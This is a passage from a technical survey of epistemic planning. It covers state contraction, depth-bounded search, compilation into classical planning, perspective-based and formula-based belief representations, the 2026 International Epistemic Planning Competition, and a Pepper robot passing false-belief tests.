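No arrow leads from x or z to y, so nobody considers y possible, even in beliefs about another's beliefs, however deeply nested, and the planner can delete it. Worlds x and z have the same facts, so they start in one group. Anne and Sally each have arrows from both worlds, and all of these arrows lead back into the group, so the planner has no reason to split it. The planner merges x and z into one world with a loop for each woman.

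This is the same state as before Anne touched the marble, so the planner drops it as a repeat in step 5. The result fits the story, since the marble is back where Sally left it and her belief is true again. Without contraction, a planner would treat the three-world state as new. If Anne kept moving the marble back and forth, the number of worlds would grow from 1 to 2, 3, 5 and then 8, reaching 144 after ten moves. With contraction, the number alternates between 1 and 2.

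Contraction keeps two worlds separate when an agent's beliefs differ between them, even if the facts are the same. In the version where Sally secretly watches through the window, the marble is in the box in both m₀ and m₁, so they start in the same group. But Sally's arrow from m₀ stays in the group, while her arrow from m₁ leads to the basket world. The planner therefore has to separate m₀ and m₁, and all three worlds remain.

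Discarding the larger state is safe because applying the same action to two bisimilar states always gives bisimilar results. Checking for repeats still takes extra computation, since two contracted states can differ only in the names of their worlds. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann's glasses planner avoids this by putting the groups in a fixed order during contraction. This makes bisimilar states identical, so the planner can look them up in its list.

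In the coordinated attack problem, contraction cannot stop the growth, because every new state makes some new sentence true.

### Other ways to store a state

EFP is a family of planners for problems in the action language mA*. In *EFP 2.0*, Fabiano, Burigana and colleagues (2020) compared ways of storing the same information. The planner uses breadth-first search and can work with either epistemic states, which it contracts, or objects called possibilities. A possibility consists of a set of facts and, for each agent, the set of possibilities that the agent considers open. Two possibilities with the same contents are the same object, so redundant copies like x and z do not accumulate. Fabiano and colleagues report that EFP 2.0 performed better than the earlier version on benchmarks from the literature.

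Both representations preserve every sentence at every depth. In the window story, for instance, the planner tracks what Anne believes about Sally even if the goal is only to put the marble in the box.

### Limiting the depth of reasoning

In *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024) contract a state to the smallest one that makes the same sentences true, considering only sentences up to a chosen depth b.

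In the window story with b = 1, the planner considers the actual world m₀ and the worlds one arrow away. Anne's arrow leads from m₀ to m₁. Only the facts in m₁ matter at this bound, and they are the same as in m₀, so m₀ can replace m₁. This leaves one world, in which the marble is in the box and both women have loops. The reduced model correctly gives B_Anne(the marble is in the box) and B_Sally(the marble is in the box), but it loses Anne's false belief about Sally. With b = 2, the planner also considers where Sally's arrow from m₁ leads, so it keeps all three worlds.

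An earlier kind of bounded contraction merged two worlds only if they agreed to depth b, however far they were from the actual world. This was stricter than necessary, because a world two arrows away can affect sentences up to depth b only through what is true within b − 2 further steps. Bolander and colleagues give an example of a chain b arrows long, with the same single fact true in every world. The earlier method keeps the whole chain, while their method reduces it to one world with a loop.

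The planner has to track the depth to which each state is accurate. Suppose a contracted state is accurate to depth 3, and the next action has the precondition K_r(box1), which has depth 1. To evaluate a sentence of depth 2 after the action, the planner may need sentences of depth 3 from before it, so the new state is accurate only to depth 2. If the accuracy would fall below the depth of the goal, the planner abandons that branch. States that lost nothing in the contraction are exempt, because they are accurate at every depth.

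The search begins with b equal to the depth of the goal and raises b by one each time it fails. If preconditions and postconditions have depth at most c and the goal has depth o, a bound of cu + o is enough to find any plan of up to u steps. In the glasses task, announcements and the goal that h knows where her glasses are both have depth 1, so a bound of 3 covers all two-step plans. The method cannot handle the common-knowledge goal of Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann's planner, because that goal has no finite depth.

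For a given b, the running time is in (b + 1)-EXPTIME, which means that in the worst case it grows like a tower of b + 1 exponentials. The reason is the number of different states. With p facts there are N₀ = 2ᵖ possibilities at depth 0. At each further depth, every one of the a agents can consider any set of the possibilities from the depth before, which gives

N_h = 2^(p + a·N_{h−1})

With two agents and two facts, N₀ is 4, N₁ is 1,024, and N₂ is 2²⁰⁵⁰, a number with 618 digits. These are upper limits, and an ordinary search reaches very few of the possible states. But they show why a planner gains so much by avoiding even one unnecessary level of reasoning.

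Bolander and colleagues compared a first implementation of their method with ordinary breadth-first search that used full contraction. Their method was consistently faster on established benchmarks, including Coin in the Box and two sets of communication problems. In most cases both planners examined about the same number of states, so their method was evidently faster because its states were smaller.

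They also designed a problem to show the method at its best. An agent in a control room has to turn on n switches, and a different colleague must supervise each one. The agent and that colleague notice when the switch goes on, while everyone else believes nothing has happened. The colleagues can also tell each other which switches are on. The goal is just to have all the switches on.

| Switches | Depth-bounded search | Ordinary search |
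|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 3 minutes | No plan within 30 minutes |

The goal has depth 0, so the depth-bounded planner starts at b = 0, where it shrinks every state to one world and ignores the communication actions, whose preconditions mention knowledge. The ordinary planner, by contrast, records each colleague's ignorance of all the other switches. By Baral and colleagues' standard, this problem is not truly epistemic, because the same plans work with every belief removed. It is a good test of whether a planner can detect that beliefs are irrelevant, but a poor guide to the method's speed on the Sally-Anne story with a goal about Sally's beliefs. Even the faster planner took about eleven times as long with nine switches as with eight.

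The published version of *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2025) presents DAEDALUS, a planner that uses the method. It outperformed EFP 2.0 on several benchmarks from the literature. Because DAEDALUS raises the bound gradually, it also returns a plan that requires the lowest depth of reasoning. That plan may be longer than one that relies on what one agent thinks another believes about a third, but it could well be better for a robot working with people.

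### Learning which states look promising

Breadth-first search gives states near the goal no priority over dead ends. Classical planners use heuristics, which are quick estimates of a state's distance from the goal, to examine the most promising states first. Good heuristics are harder to design for epistemic states because the distance to a goal can depend on the pattern of arrows as well as on which facts are true.

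A recent version of EFP, called deep, learns its estimates from examples. An epistemic state is a graph, with worlds as points and the agents' arrows as connections, so it can be the input to a graph neural network, which repeatedly combines information from connected points. The training program generates epistemic states and their distances to the nearest goal, and the network learns to predict the distance. The planner uses these predictions to choose which state to examine next.

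A wrong prediction cannot make the planner accept a false solution, because the planner still computes every state exactly and checks the goal formula in it. It can still slow the search or lead to a longer plan than necessary. Learned estimates don't help when a task has no solution, because the planner then has to examine everything, whatever the order.

### The 2026 competition

Epistemic planners used to be difficult to compare because each had its own input language and they often supported different kinds of action. The International Epistemic Planning Competition was meant to make comparison easier. It took place in summer 2026 at the ICAPS planning conference in Dublin, as a new track of the International Planning Competition. Burigana and Fabiano organised it and wrote the problems in EPDDL. They also supplied plank, a toolset with a program for reading EPDDL files, a simple breadth-first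 planner, and a validator that checks whether a plan reaches the goal.

Teams had to hand in their source code, and the organisers ran it on problems the teams had not seen. After 30 April, teams could only fix bugs. The rules ranked planners by three measures, in order of importance:

1. Correctness: how many problems the planner solved correctly.
2. Coverage: how many problems it could handle.
3. Efficiency: how little time and memory it used.

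A slow planner that solved more problems would therefore beat a fast one that solved fewer. Planners that did not use dynamic epistemic logic could also enter, provided they could translate the problems into their own format and return plans that plank accepted.

The competition required each plan to be a single list of actions. This excluded branching plans and policies, including r's plan to look into box 1 and then announce what it found. The competition therefore measured how well planners search through epistemic states, which is only part of what a robot needs when it cannot predict what it will see.

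DEPTH ("DEL Epistemic Planner with Tier Heuristics"), a planner by Halim Djerroud, took second place in the first International Epistemic Planning Competition, according to *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*, an announcement from LISV, Djerroud's engineering laboratory in Versailles. The planner uses its own heuristic search. Awards went to the best two systems, but the announcement does not name the winner or give scores. Second place alone shows little about how DEPTH compares with DAEDALUS or EFP, or how large a problem it can solve.

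### When a planner finds nothing

Under the competition's rules, a planner outputs `null` whenever it finds no solution. A user who sees this cannot tell whether the planner has proved that there is no plan or has stopped without finding one. Running out of time or memory does not prove that there is no plan, and since the general problem is undecidable, this is true however long the time limit is.

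A planner can prove that a task is unsolvable if its queue runs empty, because it has then examined every state that the actions can reach, up to bisimulation, and found the goal false in all of them. If the actions are separable, the queue for an unsolvable task always empties eventually, because the states cannot grow and so there are only finitely many.

Bolander and colleagues give a puzzle that shows both outcomes. Two players each hold a number, and both know that the numbers are consecutive and lie between 0 and some maximum. They may only say "I know your number" or "I don't know your number", and the goal is for each to know the other's number.

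Suppose the maximum is 6, the even player holds 2, and the odd player holds 1. The plan then has two steps. First, the even player says that she doesn't know the other number. This rules out 0 and 6, since she would have known if she held either. The odd player can now conclude that she has 2, so in the second step he says that he knows. If he held 3, he would still be unsure whether she had 2 or 4, so she can conclude that he has 1.

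If the maximum is 2, the odd player must hold 1, and both players know this. The even player can truthfully say only that she knows his number, and he can say only that he doesn't know hers. Neither remark rules out a world, so each leads back to the initial state. A planner that checks for repeated states empties its queue after one state, which proves that no plan exists. Without that check, it would keep adding the same remarks to its candidate plans and never stop searching.

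A search never empties its queue when the states keep growing, but another method can determine whether a plan exists if all preconditions and postconditions mention only facts. Whether an event can happen in a world then depends only on the facts there, so a program can follow a world through a long series of events by storing only the current facts, which have finitely many combinations. It can also read two such series side by side and check, event by event, whether an agent could confuse them. One can use these steps to build a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, that accepts exactly the sequences of actions that solve the task. If it accepts none, no plan exists. This works even for tasks with infinitely many states, although the automaton can become enormous for goals with deeply nested knowledge.

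For other tasks, a person may have to prove that no plan exists. In the coordinated attack problem, for example, searching could never have shown that common knowledge is unreachable.

If a depth-bounded search fails at one bound, there may still be a plan that requires deeper reasoning. The published algorithm therefore tries the next bound, so it never stops on an unsolvable task. A user can instead ask a narrower question, such as whether there is a plan of at most ten steps. Every planner can in principle answer this by trying all sequences up to that length, and for an errand in an office, a longer plan may be of little use anyway.

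Often the most likely explanation is a mistake in the model. The goal may be too strong, as K_h(box1) is in the glasses task. A user who has a plan in mind can check it with plank's validator. If the validator accepts the plan, the task is solvable and the planner was too slow. If not, the user can apply the actions one at a time to see whether one was not applicable or the goal was false at the end. A user without a plan in mind can remove parts of the goal one by one. For example, if the planner quickly solves the task once "c does not know" is removed, the next thing to check is whether the model lets r speak to h without c hearing.

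## Simpler ways to represent nested beliefs

Planners that search through full epistemic states can handle almost any combination of beliefs, but their states can grow without limit. Many tasks don't require such a wide range of beliefs. A household robot may only have to represent what a person believes and what that person thinks the robot believes. For such tasks, a planner can store beliefs in a simpler form, such as ordinary facts, a record of what each agent has seen, or logical formulas.

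The same small task can show how each of these works. r and h look into box 1 together and see h's glasses there. h leaves the room, r moves the glasses to box 2, and h comes back. Let p mean that the glasses are in box 2. They must be in one of the two boxes, so ¬p means they are in box 1. h now falsely believes the glasses are in box 1, B_h(¬p), and believes that r thinks so too, B_h B_r(¬p). The goal is for h to believe p and to believe that r does too, B_h(p) ∧ B_h B_r(p). r can achieve this in one step by opening box 2 in front of her.

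### Turning beliefs into ordinary facts

In classical planning, a fact is a label that can be true or false, so a nested belief such as "h believes that r believes p" can be represented as a single fact. *Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2015) uses this to compile epistemic planning tasks into classical ones. The compiler creates a separate fact for every belief up to a fixed nesting depth, and an ordinary classical planner then solves the task.

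Each belief must be a basic fact or its negation (a literal), preceded by any chain of "believes" and "considers possible". Agent i considers φ possible, written P_i(φ), if i does not believe φ is false, so P_i(φ) means ¬B_i(¬φ). Ten basic facts give 20 literals of depth 0. With two agents, there are four ways to make each literal one level deeper, by putting B_r, P_r, B_h or P_h in front of it.

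| Depth | New literals | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 320 | 420 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 1,700 |

In general, n facts and a agents give 2n(1 + 2a + (2a)² + … + (2a)ᵈ) literals up to depth d. Some are redundant, such as B_h B_h(p), which means the same as B_h(p) if h is always right about her own beliefs. Without these repeats, the total for depth 3 would be 580 instead of 1,700, but would still grow exponentially with depth.

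The compiled task describes everything from the point of view of one agent, here r. If p is in the state, r believes p, and if neither p nor ¬p is in it, r is undecided. When h comes back into the room, the state contains seven facts: p, two about what h believes or considers possible, and four about her view of what r believes.

Nothing in a classical planner stops B_h(p) and B_h(¬p) from both being true. The compiler therefore gives each action extra effects:

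- When an action adds a belief, it also adds everything that follows from that belief. For example, B_h(p) brings P_h(p) with it.
- When an action adds a belief, it removes the negation of that belief.
- When an action removes a belief, it also removes any belief that would imply it.
- If r is unsure whether an effect occurs, the action removes the negation of that effect.

Opening box 2 in front of h has two main effects, which the compiler expands as follows:

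| Main effect | Facts added | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|
| B_h(p) | B_h(p), P_h(p) | B_h(¬p), P_h(¬p) |
| B_h B_r(p) | B_h B_r(p), B_h P_r(p), P_h B_r(p), P_h P_r(p) | The same four with ¬p in place of p |

Both parts of the goal are now true. The action replaces h's false belief with a true one. With the standard product update, she would instead have lost all her arrows when she saw the truth and ended up believing everything.

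The rule about uncertain effects applies if r calls out from the next room and does not know whether h heard. The action then removes B_h(¬p) without adding B_h(p), so r stops assuming that h is mistaken but does not assume that she knows the truth.

As in EPDDL, the modeller only has to state when each agent notices an action, and the compiler derives the nested effects. h was outside when r moved the glasses, so the action did not change her beliefs.

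"She believes they are in box 1 or box 2" is not a literal, so the compiled task cannot contain it. This restriction lets the compiler work out all consequences in advance, because two consistent literals never combine to imply a third and each can be handled separately. If h could believe box1 ∨ box2 and then learn ¬box1, box2 would follow only from the two together, and the compiler would have to account for every such combination.

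A modeller can add particular inferences by hand. In the original glasses task, the modeller can give the action of looking into box 1 two outcomes, one that adds box1 and another that adds box2. If box 1 is empty, r then correctly concludes box2, but only because the modeller wrote that inference into the action.

In *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, Muise, Belle and colleagues (2021) extended the compiler to actions with several possible outcomes, so that it can also produce policies. They proved that, within the two restrictions, the compiled task has a solution exactly when the original does. One of their test domains was Corridor, in which agents walk between rooms and announce a secret, truthfully or not, to everyone in the same room or next door.

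| Agents | Depth | Facts | Time to compile | Time to find a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 558 | 0.8 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 7 | 3 | 5,950 | 16 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 56 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | 30 minutes | Out of memory |
| 7 | 5 | – | Out of memory | – |

These fact counts match the formula for a single secret, plus 40 facts that the compiler does not nest. Muise and colleagues let the modeller mark some facts, such as the layout of a building, as always known to everyone, so the compiler does not create beliefs about them. Even so, seven agents at depth 5 would have needed more than a million facts.

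In Grapevine, agents move between rooms and share or lie about their secrets. With four agents and depth 2, compiling and planning took about 15 seconds, and with eight agents it took nine to ten minutes. On one four-agent problem of depth 1, the compiled version took half a second, while EFP 2.0, which searches through full epistemic states, took 45 minutes. With the irrelevant facts removed by hand, EFP 2.0 took 100 seconds. Much of the extra time had therefore gone to tracking irrelevant beliefs.

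Compilation also benefits from progress in classical planning. On one search-and-rescue problem, Muise and colleagues cut the planning time from 27 minutes to 18 seconds just by switching to a newer classical planner. On another, they found a 73-step plan in nine seconds. They acknowledge that the method handles deep nesting poorly, but report that most of the interesting uses they have found need only depth 1 or 2.

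Filippos Kominis and Hector Geffner published a different compilation in 2015. According to Muise and colleagues, it handles arbitrary formulas, so it can represent h knowing that the glasses are in box 1 or box 2. But it assumes that the agents start with common knowledge and that the effects of every action are common knowledge. It therefore cannot represent r moving the glasses without h noticing. For a robot that has to correct people's mistakes, this is a worse restriction than the lack of "or".

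Researchers still use compilation. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests theory of mind in AI agents in a simulated home, compiles its goals to verify them. In one task, a bowl has to be on a table, a cabinet has to be open, and agent 0 has to know that agent 1 knows where the bowl is. The compiler creates a fact for this nested knowledge and an action by which agent 1 tells agent 0 what it knows, then adds the new fact to the goal. The result is an ordinary classical planning problem. Engesser and Miller's *Implicit Coordination Using FOND Planning* likewise moves implicit coordination into a setting without epistemic states, where actions with several possible outcomes help agents take each other's perspective.

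### Working out beliefs from what agents have seen

People often know something because they can see it. Cooper, Herzig and colleagues, in *A Simple Account of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2016), base a whole logic on this idea. S_i p means that agent i sees whether p is true, and K_i(p) is defined as p ∧ S_i p. Seeing can nest too, so S_h S_r p means that h sees whether r sees whether p is true. Nested knowledge then breaks down into a list of simple facts:

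K_h K_r(p) = p ∧ S_r p ∧ S_h p ∧ S_h S_r p

In the small task, p and S_r p are true after r moves the glasses. Opening box 2 in front of h also makes S_h p and S_h S_r p true, so h now knows that r knows. A translator can write all four formulas as ordinary PDDL facts. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning.

Cooper and colleagues tested this on a student who wants to read an exam in the teacher's office without the teacher knowing. If the teacher always closes the door on leaving, no plan exists, and the planner they used found none. If the door can stay open while the teacher is out, the planner found a four-step plan in which the teacher opens the door, and the student goes in, reads the exam and leaves.

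They also tested the gossip problem, in which friends telephone each other to exchange all the secrets they know. For n ≥ 4 friends, 2n − 4 calls are enough for everyone to know every secret. If everyone must also know that everyone knows, and so on to depth D, (D + 1)(n − 2) calls are enough. Five friends therefore need nine calls for depth 2, and the planner confirmed that no shorter plan works. Cooper and colleagues do not give solving times.

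The logic covers only knowledge, so it can express that h doesn't know p, but not that h believes ¬p. It also gives agents no memory. In the exam problem, the modeller had to forbid the teacher from leaving the office after seeing the student read the exam, because she would have stopped knowing that the student had read it once she could no longer see the student. For two different facts p and q, K_i(p ∨ q) is equivalent to K_i(p) ∨ K_i(q), so an agent can't know that the glasses are in box 1 or box 2 without knowing which box they are in.

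Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2019), in *What you get is what you see*, replaced the list of "sees" facts with a small program for each agent. Its input is a state, and its output is the part of that state which the agent can see. Writing O_i for this program, it has to meet three conditions:

- O_i(s) is part of s, so an agent sees only what is there.
- O_i(O_i(s)) = O_i(s), so the visible part still contains everything the agent sees.
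- If s is part of s′, then O_i(s) is part of O_i(s′), so adding information to a state never hides anything.

To check K_h K_r(p), the planner works out what h sees, then what r sees within that. It does this only when it needs the answer, so it doesn't have to compile a list of beliefs in advance. The program can also use geometry, for example to work out what is visible to a camera from its position, direction and angle of view, which would be very awkward to write as a list of facts.

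Hu and colleagues compared their planner with the compiler of Muise and colleagues and found that neither the nesting depth nor the number of agents slowed theirs down. *Planning with Perspectives* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2022), the journal version, also reports that their planner scaled significantly better than the one they compared it with.

#### Adding memory

What h currently sees cannot explain why she still believes her glasses are in box 1 after she has left the room. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky therefore added memory in *Planning with Multi-Agent Belief Using Justified Perspectives* (2023). An agent continues to believe what it saw until it sees evidence of a change. The planner keeps the whole history of states and looks up the last time each agent saw each thing.

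| What happens | Where the glasses are | Who sees them | Where h believes they are | Where h believes r believes they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r and h look into box 1 | Box 1 | r and h | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| h leaves | Box 1 | Nobody | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| r moves the glasses | Box 2 | r | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| h returns | Box 2 | Nobody | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| r opens box 2 in front of h | Box 2 | r and h | Box 2 | Box 2 |

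To fill in the last column, the planner rewrites the history as h believes it happened, then applies the same procedure to that version for r. If f_i(s) is the history s as agent i believes it happened, B_h B_r(φ) is true exactly when φ is true at the end of f_r(f_h(s)). Each additional "believes" adds one rewriting, so the time to check a sentence grows only linearly with the number of nested beliefs. Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada's timeline works in much the same way.

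Suppose h looks into box 1 instead and finds it empty. She would have seen the glasses if they were still there, so the planner drops her old belief. A person would conclude that the glasses are in box 2, but the planner records that h has no belief about where they are. Each agent's version of the history can hold at most one value for their location, so it cannot contain "box 1 or box 2".

Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, extended the method to groups. In their main example, a number n is hidden in a box. Agent a looks and sees 2. The number then drops to 1 without agent a noticing, and agent b looks and sees 1. Each agent watches the other look, but they never see the number together, so they cannot have common knowledge of it. Agent a believes that both saw 2, and agent b believes that both saw 1, so they have a common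 belief that n is less than 3.

To compute common belief, the planner collects each agent's version of the history, then each agent's version of those versions, and continues until a round adds nothing new. In the worst case the number of rounds is exponential, but in the tests it averaged at most 3.5.

Hu and colleagues tested the planner on this number task and on Grapevine with four agents. The number tasks took at most 0.3 seconds. In Grapevine, the deepest goal, a common belief about a common belief, nested four times, took 1.4 seconds. The slowest goal took about two and a half minutes. It required everyone to believe that everyone believed a secret, without this being common belief, and the planner generated almost 9,000 states before finding a six-step plan. The planner spent most of that time checking beliefs. Each check took about a hundredth of a second, but the search used no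 heuristic and made more than 13,000 of them.

Assuming that unseen things stay the same is reasonable for glasses in a shut box, but less so for many other things. In *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Epistemic Planning*, Herzig (2020) asks whether someone who leaves a room while the light is on still believes much later that it is on. Herzig lists the "expiry date" of beliefs among the problems that any real application has to solve. A robot using justified perspectives as Hu and colleagues define them would assume that h still believes what she saw last week.

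### Storing beliefs as formulas

A planner can also store one long formula describing the world and everyone's beliefs, and change it after each action. *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2018) presents MEPK, a planner that does this. Its formulas can contain "or" at any level.

MEPK first rewrites every formula in a standard form that makes it quick to check what follows from it. The form lists an agent's possibilities:

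∇_i{φ₁, …, φₙ} = B_i(φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φₙ) ∧ P_i(φ₁) ∧ … ∧ P_i(φₙ)

The formula ∇_i{φ1, …, φn} means that agent i believes one of the φs is true and considers each of them possible. ∇_h{box1, box2} therefore describes h's beliefs at the start of the original glasses task, which a compiled literal or a "sees" fact cannot do.

In the small task, the formula before r opens box 2 is

p ∧ ∇_r{p} ∧ ∇_h{¬p ∧ ∇_r{¬p}}

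and the effect of opening it is ∇_h{p ∧ ∇_r{p}}. MEPK works from the outside in:

1. The effect says nothing about the facts outside h's beliefs or about r's own beliefs, so p and ∇_r{p} stay the same.
2. h has one possibility, which contains ¬p. The effect requires p, so MEPK changes ¬p to p.
3. Inside that possibility, r also has one possibility, ¬p. MEPK changes this to p too.

The result, p ∧ ∇_r{p} ∧ ∇_h{p ∧ ∇_r{p}}, satisfies the goal. At each level, the problem of changing a belief reduces to an easier one with one less level of nesting, until only facts are left to change.

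MEPK distinguishes between belief revision, for learning about an unchanged world, and update, for tracking changes in the world. In the earlier lamp example, h believes that the lamp is on if and only if the glasses are in box 1. If she finds them there, revision lets her conclude that the lamp is on. If she instead hears that someone has just put them there, update separately changes each possibility she considers, so she still doesn't know whether the lamp is on. MEPK uses revision after an agent looks at something, and update after an agent moves or tells something.

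MEPK's plans can branch. In one example, two agents start in the middle of three rooms, and each of two boxes is in one of the outer rooms. Agent 1 has to find out where box 1 is, and agent 2 where box 2 is. Agent 1 goes left and looks for box 1. If box 1 is there, agent 2 goes right and looks for box 2. If it isn't, agent 1 can infer that box 1 is on the right, so it looks for box 2 in the left room and tells agent 2 the result. The plan relies on what the agents can infer from not finding a box, and nobody had to write those inferences into the actions.

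Huang and colleagues compared MEPK with the two compilations from 2015. The times are in seconds and include any translation. A dash means the researchers had no version of the problem for that planner.

| Problem | Agents | Depth | MEPK | Muise and colleagues | Kominis and Geffner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Corridor | 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.37 | – |
| Corridor | 7 | 1 | 13.88 | 0.20 | – |
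| Grapevine | 4 | 2 | 0.14 | 1.82 | – |
| Finding four boxes in four rooms | 2 | 1 | 77 | – | 2,116 |

MEPK usually took less time in total because it skipped the compilation, although its search was slower. On the last problem, Kominis and Geffner's version spent only two of its 2,116 seconds searching. But with seven agents in Corridor, MEPK spent nearly all of its 14 seconds on preparation before the search. Rewriting a formula in the standard form can make it exponentially longer.

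The deepest test had depth 7 and took 0.14 seconds. In it, two agents each process part of a product, tell each other whether they succeeded, and then decide whether to assemble it or start again. MEPK was slower when there were many ways of looking or asking. A five-player card game with 100 possible questions took 28 seconds.

Muise and colleagues later reported a very different result on Grapevine. Their planner solved the smallest problem in under a second, while MEPK ran out of memory within seconds. But they had to convert the compiled version into MEPK's language, which produced more than 12,000 lines, and they acknowledged that the comparison was unfair. Huang and colleagues' own version of Grapevine ran quickly, so how someone writes the problem evidently matters as much as which planner solves it.

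MEPK treats only fixed background facts as common knowledge, such as the fact that each box is in exactly one room. When r tells h something face to face, it becomes common knowledge between them, but the modeller has to approximate this with a few levels of nested belief. Huang and colleagues therefore left out puzzles that depend on public announcements.

### Choosing a representation

Compiled literals or justified perspectives are usually enough for a robot that corrects people's mistakes about where things are. Compilation suits a small number of agents and shallow nesting, while perspectives work better when beliefs come mainly from sight or the nesting is deeper. Stored formulas are more suitable if the robot has to reason about someone who knows her glasses are in one of two boxes but not which. A task that combines false beliefs, either-or beliefs and new common knowledge needs full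 epistemic states.

The depths in the table are the greatest that the researchers solved in the tests described above, not theoretical limits.

| Representation | Can she believe "box 1 or box 2"? | Common knowledge or belief | Greatest depth solved | Can beliefs be false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled literals (Muise and colleagues) | No | Only for facts that everyone always knows | 5 | Yes |
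| Compilation for public actions (Kominis and Geffner) | Yes | Yes, everyone knows the effects of every action | 1, in Huang and colleagues' comparison | No |
| "Sees" facts (Cooper and colleagues) | No | No | 2 | No |
| Justified perspectives (Hu and colleagues) | No | Yes | Common belief, nested four times | Yes |
| Stored formulas (Huang and colleagues) | Yes | Only for fixed background facts | 7 | Yes |

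## How a robot tracks what people believe from its sensors

The planners described so far start from a correct account of what happened and who noticed. A robot has to produce that account from camera images, and any mistake in it can make the robot wrong about what somebody believes. Dissing and Bolander implemented the whole process, from camera images to beliefs, on Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics. The robot watches people move objects and answers questions about their beliefs.

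Two people stand behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes with lids. Two cameras on tripods beside the robot record colour and distance, one covering the table and the other the people.

### From images to actions

The program turns these images into an epistemic state in five stages:

1. Detectors search each image for faces, body poses and printed markers. Every cube and box carries its own marker, so the robot does not have to recognise objects by their appearance.
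2. A tracker gives each object and person a position in three-dimensional space. It reports when someone or something appears and when it can no longer follow them.
3. If-then rules turn positions into events. If A's hand enters a small sphere around a cube, A has picked the cube up. If that cube then disappears inside a region around the opening of a box, A has put it in the box.
4. The program translates each event into a logical action.
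5. It applies the action to the epistemic state.

In the table, In(c, b) means that cube c is in box b. A plus sign makes a fact true, and a minus sign makes it false.

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| A takes cube c out of box b | A: −In(c, b) |
| A puts cube c in box b | A: +In(c, b) |
| Someone appears or disappears | Everyone in view now sees each other, and nobody in view sees or is seen by anyone out of view |

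### Who sees whom

The last row changes facts of the form sees(i, j), which mean that agent i is watching agent j and notices whatever j does. Bolander uses these facts as conditions on the arrows in his event models. An earlier logic recorded only whether an agent was paying attention to everything, but Bolander needed pairs of agents for a version of the window story in which John secretly watches Mary, so sees(John, Mary) is true and sees(Mary, John) is false. People can also be wrong about these facts, as Mary is when she believes John doesn't see her.

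When agent i acts, Dissing and Bolander's program makes two copies of every world. In the "seen" copy the action has happened, and in the "unseen" copy nothing has changed. The actual world is in the seen copy. If agent j had an arrow from world w to world v before the action, the new arrows are:

- From the unseen copy of w, j's arrow leads to the unseen copy of v.
- From the seen copy of w, j's arrow leads to the seen copy of v if j observed the action, and to the unseen copy of v if not.

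Agent j observes an action by agent i if sees(j, i) is true or if the action changes whom j sees. Agents always observe their own actions. The program then drops every world that can't be reached from the actual world by following arrows. This amounts to a product update with two events, the action and the null event.

Suppose A puts the red cube in box 1 and leaves, and B moves it to box 2. While A is out, sees(A, B) is false, so A's arrow leads to an unseen copy where the cube is still in box 1, while B's arrow stays in the seen copy. This gives the two-world state of the Sally-Anne story.

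As printed, the rule checks sees(j, i) only in the actual world. That is enough for this robot, because it treats all arrivals and departures as public, even for people who are outside at the time. But the rule would give the wrong answer in the window story. John sees Mary move the object, so the rule would count him as an observer even in the worlds that Mary considers possible, and she would believe that he knows she moved it. Bolander's original version gives the right answer because it checks the condition in each world separately. Pepper's tracker could not detect John at the window anyway, because it cannot register that one person sees another without being seen.

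### Answering questions and volunteering information

When someone asks Pepper where A believes the red cube is, a speech recogniser transcribes the question and a grammar turns it into the query B_A In(red, x). The program then finds every box x that makes the query true in the epistemic state. After the story above, it finds box 1, and the robot says that A believes the cube is there. A question about what A believes B believes becomes B_A B_B In(red, x), and questions with more levels of belief work the same way.

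Queries also let the robot decide when to speak without being asked a question. If A says that she has come to pick up the red cube, the program looks for a box x that satisfies

In(red, x) ∧ ¬B_A In(red, x)

If there is one, the robot tells her that the cube is in that box. If not, she already knows, and it stays silent. In another demonstration, A does not have to say anything. The program takes a hand near box b as a sign that A wants something from it, and looks for a cube x that satisfies

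¬In(x, b) ∧ B_A In(x, b)

For each such cube, the robot tells her where it is now.

Dissing and Bolander describe the first query as a test for a false belief, but it would also pick out someone who had no idea where the cube was. This robot never has to distinguish the two, because its initial state has one world and each update leaves every person with exactly one arrow from each world. People in the model can therefore be mistaken but never unsure. To represent h not knowing which box holds her glasses, the robot would need an initial state with more worlds.

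### The false-belief tests

Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot took part in 25 runs of the Sally-Anne story, in different places and lighting. The robot identified the false belief correctly in all 25. In most runs, however, it missed at least one action, usually because a cube moved so fast that its marker blurred, and the experimenters asked the participant to repeat the action. The perfect score therefore shows that the robot reasoned correctly once people had corrected its perception, which nobody would be doing in a home.

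Dissing and Bolander also invented a second-order story with three people. Everyone starts in the room, with the red cube in box 1. The numbers in the table are box numbers.

| What happens | Who sees the cube move | A believes | B believes | A believes B believes | B believes A believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaves, and B moves the cube to box 2 | B and C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B leaves, and C moves it back to box 1 | C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
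| A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves | A and C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At the end, A and B both know where the cube is, but each is wrong about what the other believes. When asked, the robot correctly answered that A believes the cube is in box 2, and that A believes B believes it is in box 1. Dissing and Bolander had worked the story out on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot, without programming anything specific to the story. To their knowledge, no robot had passed a higher-order test before. They don't report the number of runs, so the demonstration shows that the robot can do this but not how reliably.

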